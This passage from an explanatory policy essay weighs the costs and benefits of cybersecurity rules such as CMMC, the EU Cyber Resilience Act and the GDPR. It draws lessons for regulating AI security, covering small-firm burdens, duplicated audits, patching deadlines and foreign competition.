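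The cost figure is probably too low. It assumes that each manufacturer sells one product, though a large company may sell hundreds, and it leaves out the time companies spend learning the rules. If the true cost were twice the estimate and the true savings a fifth of the lower savings estimate, the act would save €36 billion a year against a cost of €58 billion. It would pay for itself in under two years if most of that cost came at the start, but it would lose money if companies paid €58 billion every year. The Commission could not separate one-off costs from yearly ones, so its figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

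More detailed estimates are available for CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme for defence contractors. The Department of Defense estimates the total cost at about $4 billion a year, according to *Report Under 5 U.S.C. § 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The department's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), breaks the cost down by company. Level 2 checks whether contractors meet the 110 existing security requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more to protect against skilled, well-funded attackers.

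| Estimated cost per company | Small contractor | Larger contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 protections, to set up | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 protections, to maintain each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

The Level 2 figures cover only the cost of proving that the protections exist. The department left out the cost of building them because contractors were supposed to have built them by the end of 2017, although its inspector general had found that many had not. *Impact of CMMC Options for DIB Contractors*, a consultancy's white paper, puts preparation and implementation at $40,000 to more than $250,000. A small contractor that started with very few protections could therefore pay more than three times the official figure.

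Officials could make the same mistake in estimating the cost of an AI law. If the law required developers to prove they had kept their published security promises, officials might count only the auditors' fees. A developer that had not kept its promises would also have to pay for the missing defences.

### Why small companies pay more in proportion

A Level 2 assessment costs a larger contractor only about 13% more than it costs a small one. The yearly cost is about 1.7% of sales for a company that sells $2 million a year, and less than 0.01% for one that sells $500 million. At Level 1, where companies assess themselves, a small contractor pays more than a larger one even in dollars, at $5,977 a year compared with $4,042. The Department of Defense assumes that the small company hires an outside IT provider at $260 an hour, while the larger one uses its own specialist at $97.

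Software has the same problem because a company must secure a product once, however many copies it sells. The Commission assumed that an average product costs €140,000 to develop. Under its other assumptions, a company with no security process would spend another €42,700 on secure development, €18,400 on testing and €12,600 on documentation and reporting. This extra €73,700 is about €74 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers and about 7 cents for one with a million.

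Governments can reduce some of these costs. ENISA's *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends financial support and templates for technical documentation. Templates would help with documentation and proving conformity, which Martel Innovate's *Cyber Resilience Act for SMEs*, a summary of the survey, calls small companies' biggest compliance challenge. But more than half of the €73,700 is for secure development, which templates can't replace. Phasing in requirements can also help. Friedman (2025), in *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*, reports that the Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC over three years partly to limit the financial impact on small companies.

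Small companies also buy software, so they would benefit if their suppliers made it more secure. In the Commission's consultation, they generally did not expect mandatory rules to put them at a disadvantage against larger competitors. However, companies that answer a cybersecurity consultation may be better prepared than those that don't.

Security costs are unlikely to be the main barrier for a company that wants to compete with the largest AI developers. Three years of CMMC Level 3 protection would cost a larger defence contractor about $33.5 million, roughly 3% of a $1 billion training budget. An AI developer's share could be higher, because the estimate is for a defence contractor's network and CMMC does not require the isolated storage and confidential computing that RAND lists for SL4.

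The $20 million biology start-up from the earlier example would be much worse off. Even at the small contractor's rate, three years of protection would cost about $4.2 million, or about a fifth of the company's value. Such a rule might well keep the start-up out of the market. But if its model could help someone make a pathogen, part of the rule's purpose is to keep the company out until it can protect the model.

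### What happened after the GDPR

The strongest claims that regulation drives out small competitors come from studies of the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused more than a third of the available apps to leave and that the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%. The number of new apps that went on to become popular fell almost as much, so people would have wanted some of the missing apps. Using an economic model, they estimate that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

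Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, give a better explanation for most of the departures, which is that Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store did not shrink in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Google's stricter reviews may also explain part of the fall in new apps.

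The survey by Janßen and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. These are shares of developers, not of apps, and some of the abandoned apps may have had very few users. The survey also left out developers who had already given up. The GDPR probably stopped some useful apps, but the evidence does not support the claim that it removed a third of the market.

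The GDPR may also have helped the largest companies. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, cites a study by Johnson and colleagues, which found that websites used fewer outside firms for services such as advertising and tracking after the GDPR. The study also found that market concentration rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. But Janßen and colleagues note that the fall in the use of outside firms was temporary.

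The total cost seems small for an average company. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European companies with similar American ones. It estimates that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of most companies' costs. But an average can hide severe effects on a few companies, especially small ones. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* cites earlier surveys in which compliance typically cost from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies to $70 million for large ones. At those costs, a small company with 1/400 of a large company's sales would pay about ten times as much per dollar of sales.

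A privacy law is an imperfect guide to a security law because it also limits how companies make money. In the German survey, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A security rule adds costs too, but companies recover part of them by having fewer breaches. When the example bank raises its security spending by 3.16 million dollars, its expected losses fall by half that amount. The GDPR also applied to the smallest app developers, whom an AI security law could exempt.

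### Large companies pass the rules on

Exempting small companies gives them only limited protection, because their large customers can impose the same duties by contract. Under CMMC, a defence contractor must pass the requirements on to its subcontractors, and they to theirs, whenever the work involves the protected information. In an average year, 31,338 companies received contracts containing the main cybersecurity clause, and three-quarters of them were small.

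Large deployers have similar reasons to question their AI suppliers. Suppose a company with 30 employees sells invoice-reading software to 20 banks, and each bank sends it a different security questionnaire that takes 40 hours to answer. The company spends 800 hours on them, or 20 weeks of one employee's time. If a rule covered only the banks, its official cost estimate would probably leave out those hours.

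Some of the pressure on suppliers is useful. If criminals can tamper with the invoice software, they can attack all 20 banks through it, so exempting the supplier would defeat much of the rule's purpose. The waste comes from having 20 banks check the same supplier for the same things. CMMC avoids some of this by recording a contractor's result in a single government database, so nobody has to repeat the assessment for each contract. It also exempts contracts for off-the-shelf products and bases a subcontractor's required level on the information it handles.

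An AI rule could copy these features. If one shared assessment took the software company 100 hours and all 20 banks accepted it, the company would save 700 hours. The banks could then limit their own questions to suppliers whose products can change what the agent reads or whom it pays.

### When paperwork takes time from protection

Companies can pass a security audit and remain easy to attack. Target was certified only months before thieves stole its customers' card numbers. Critics also argue that audits make security worse by taking up security staff's time. Salivio (2026), in *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness*, quotes Merlin Gillespie of the security company Cybanetix, who says that British policy has turned security chiefs into "paperwork administrators". Gillespie blames audits and supplier questionnaires, among other things, but he gives no figures for the time they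 take, and he sells services that compete for the same budgets.

In its CMMC estimates, the Department of Defense expects a larger contractor's IT specialists to spend about 470 hours on each Level 2 assessment, or nearly 12 weeks of work for one person every three years. Even a company with only two specialists would lose 4% of their time. But if it faced ten such rules, each with its own assessment, it would lose about 40%. Duplication is therefore a much stronger objection than the time any one audit takes.

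Incident reporting rules already overlap. If thieves stole a frontier model's weights and used them to injure someone, the developer could have to report to California, New York and, if it has signed the EU's code of practice, the EU, each by a different deadline. The engineers who know what happened would have to help with these reports while still trying to contain the attack. Authorities could avoid most of this duplicated work by agreeing on one short form for the first few days and accepting a single full report later.

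Some paperwork makes companies safer. Salivio's article also quotes Dan Lattimer of Semperis, another security company, who points out that only 25% of British businesses have a formal incident response plan. A written plan costs little and helps staff who would otherwise have to improvise during an attack. A regulator can test the plan by staging a mock incident, which takes a day and is much harder to fake than a document.

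### Rules that go out of date

The Pentagon announced CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program for contractors, in 2019, published a first version in 2020, and redesigned it after about 750 public comments. The main rule, completed in October 2024, requires contractors to follow the February 2020 edition of NIST's security requirements, which was written before companies gave language models access to their payment systems. A detailed AI rule that took five years to write could be just as out of date when it took effect.

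Clinton reports a related complaint from security chiefs in five critical industries, who say that a one-time review cannot govern systems that change and act continuously. Vassilev's work at NIST suggests that filters need constant updates, so a one-time certificate for them would soon be out of date. But many other protections, such as a payment cap, change slowly. A rule from 2015 that required multifactor authentication and limited access to sensitive systems would still prevent many attacks today.

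Lawmakers could put the protections that change slowly in the law and leave filters and tests to a standard that experts revise every year. Clinton wants rules to expire if they fail a cost-benefit test. Automatic expiry is risky because a busy or divided legislature may let a useful rule lapse, as happened with the American rules for chemical plants. A safer arrangement would require a review by a fixed date and keep the old rule in force until a new one replaced it.

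Rules can also become outdated because protection gets cheaper. Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that software has a particular property. It has traditionally been extremely expensive. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. But AI models can now write many such proofs, which could make the method much cheaper.

Each proof covers only the property it states. A proof could show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Nobody can write an equally precise description of a dishonest invoice, so this method will not make a language model immune to prompt injection. But it could prove that the bank's payment software never sends more than €500 without the customer's confirmation.

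The Gordon–Loeb formula shows what cheaper protection could do to a rule. Suppose each dollar buys ten times as much protection as before, so that α rises from 1 to 10:

| | Bank's own choice | Chance that an attack succeeds | Best for society | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old price (α = 1) | 2.16 million | 16% | 5.32 million | 8% |
| New price (α = 10) | 0.9 million | 5% | 1.9 million | 2.5% |

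A rule requiring the bank to spend 5.32 million would now make it spend far too much. A rule requiring it to keep the chance of a successful attack below 8% would have no effect, because the bank would already be below that level. The bank's security would still fall short of what is best for society, so the regulator would have a reason to tighten the target. Falling prices weaken the objection that security costs too much, but they do not lead companies to take other people's losses into account.

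### The risks of patching in a hurry

AI also finds software flaws faster, which pressures companies to fix them faster, but hasty fixes can cause failures too. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike had not rushed out that update to meet a patching deadline, but a poorly tested patch carries the same risk.

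One case is weak evidence about how often updates fail, but the risk of failure means a strict patching deadline can backfire. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs the example bank $2 million. Testing the patch for three days would cut that chance to 0.1% but leave the flaw unpatched in the meantime, and a successful attack would cost the bank $20 million.

| Chance of a successful attack during the three days | Expected cost of patching at once | Expected cost of testing first |
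|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (a system open to the internet) | $20,000 | $102,000 |
| 0.05% (a well-isolated internal system) | $20,000 | $12,000 |

The bank should patch the exposed system immediately but test the patch before installing it on the isolated one. A three-day deadline for both systems would allow this, but a one-day deadline would force the bank to patch the isolated system before it had finished testing. A good rule would set shorter deadlines for exposed systems and for flaws that criminals already exploit. It would also let a company use a temporary safeguard, such as switching off the agent's payments, until engineers had tested the patch.

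### Foreign competitors

The argument that security rules help foreign competitors is simplest for frontier developers. If American rules delay American models by two months, Chinese developers may catch up by that much. Supporters of strict rules reply that a foreign developer gains much more if it can steal a finished model. Which side is right depends on how far ahead the leading developer is and how much the rules reduce the risk of theft.

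Suppose that without new rules, foreign rivals have a 40% chance of stealing a developer's best model, which would wipe out its lead. Strict security cuts the chance to 10% but delays the developer by two months:

| Developer's lead at the start | Expected lead without the rules | Expected lead with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.2 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
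| 4 months | 2.4 months | 1.8 months |

With these invented figures, the rules help a developer whose lead is longer than six months and hurt one whose lead is shorter. If the delay were only one month, the rules would help any developer with a lead of more than three months. The calculation overstates the effect of theft in one respect, because a thief who copies a model does not gain all the skills needed to build the next one. It also leaves out distillation, which foreign rivals can use to narrow the gap however well a developer guards its weights.

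Attempts to steal valuable technology are well documented. The Department of Defense cites American agencies' reports that Russian state-backed hackers regularly targeted defence contractors between January 2020 and February 2022 and obtained information revealing plans for developing weapons. Estimates of what such thefts cost are much less reliable. The department repeats a figure of $300 billion a year for stolen American intellectual property, but it dates from 2010, and the department also cites a report on how hard it is to calculate an exact number.

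For deployers and software companies, which companies the law covers matters more than a lead of a few months. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based, so a foreign company can't undercut European ones there by ignoring it. European companies could still be at a disadvantage in countries without such rules. The Commission expected a better reputation for security to win them customers abroad, but its reviewers asked for a fuller analysis of the effects on competitiveness.

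Governments can also reduce the delay that rules cause by announcing requirements early enough for a developer to build secure storage for its next model while it is still selling the current one. A rule that took effect without warning would either hold up a finished model or let the developer release it without the protection.
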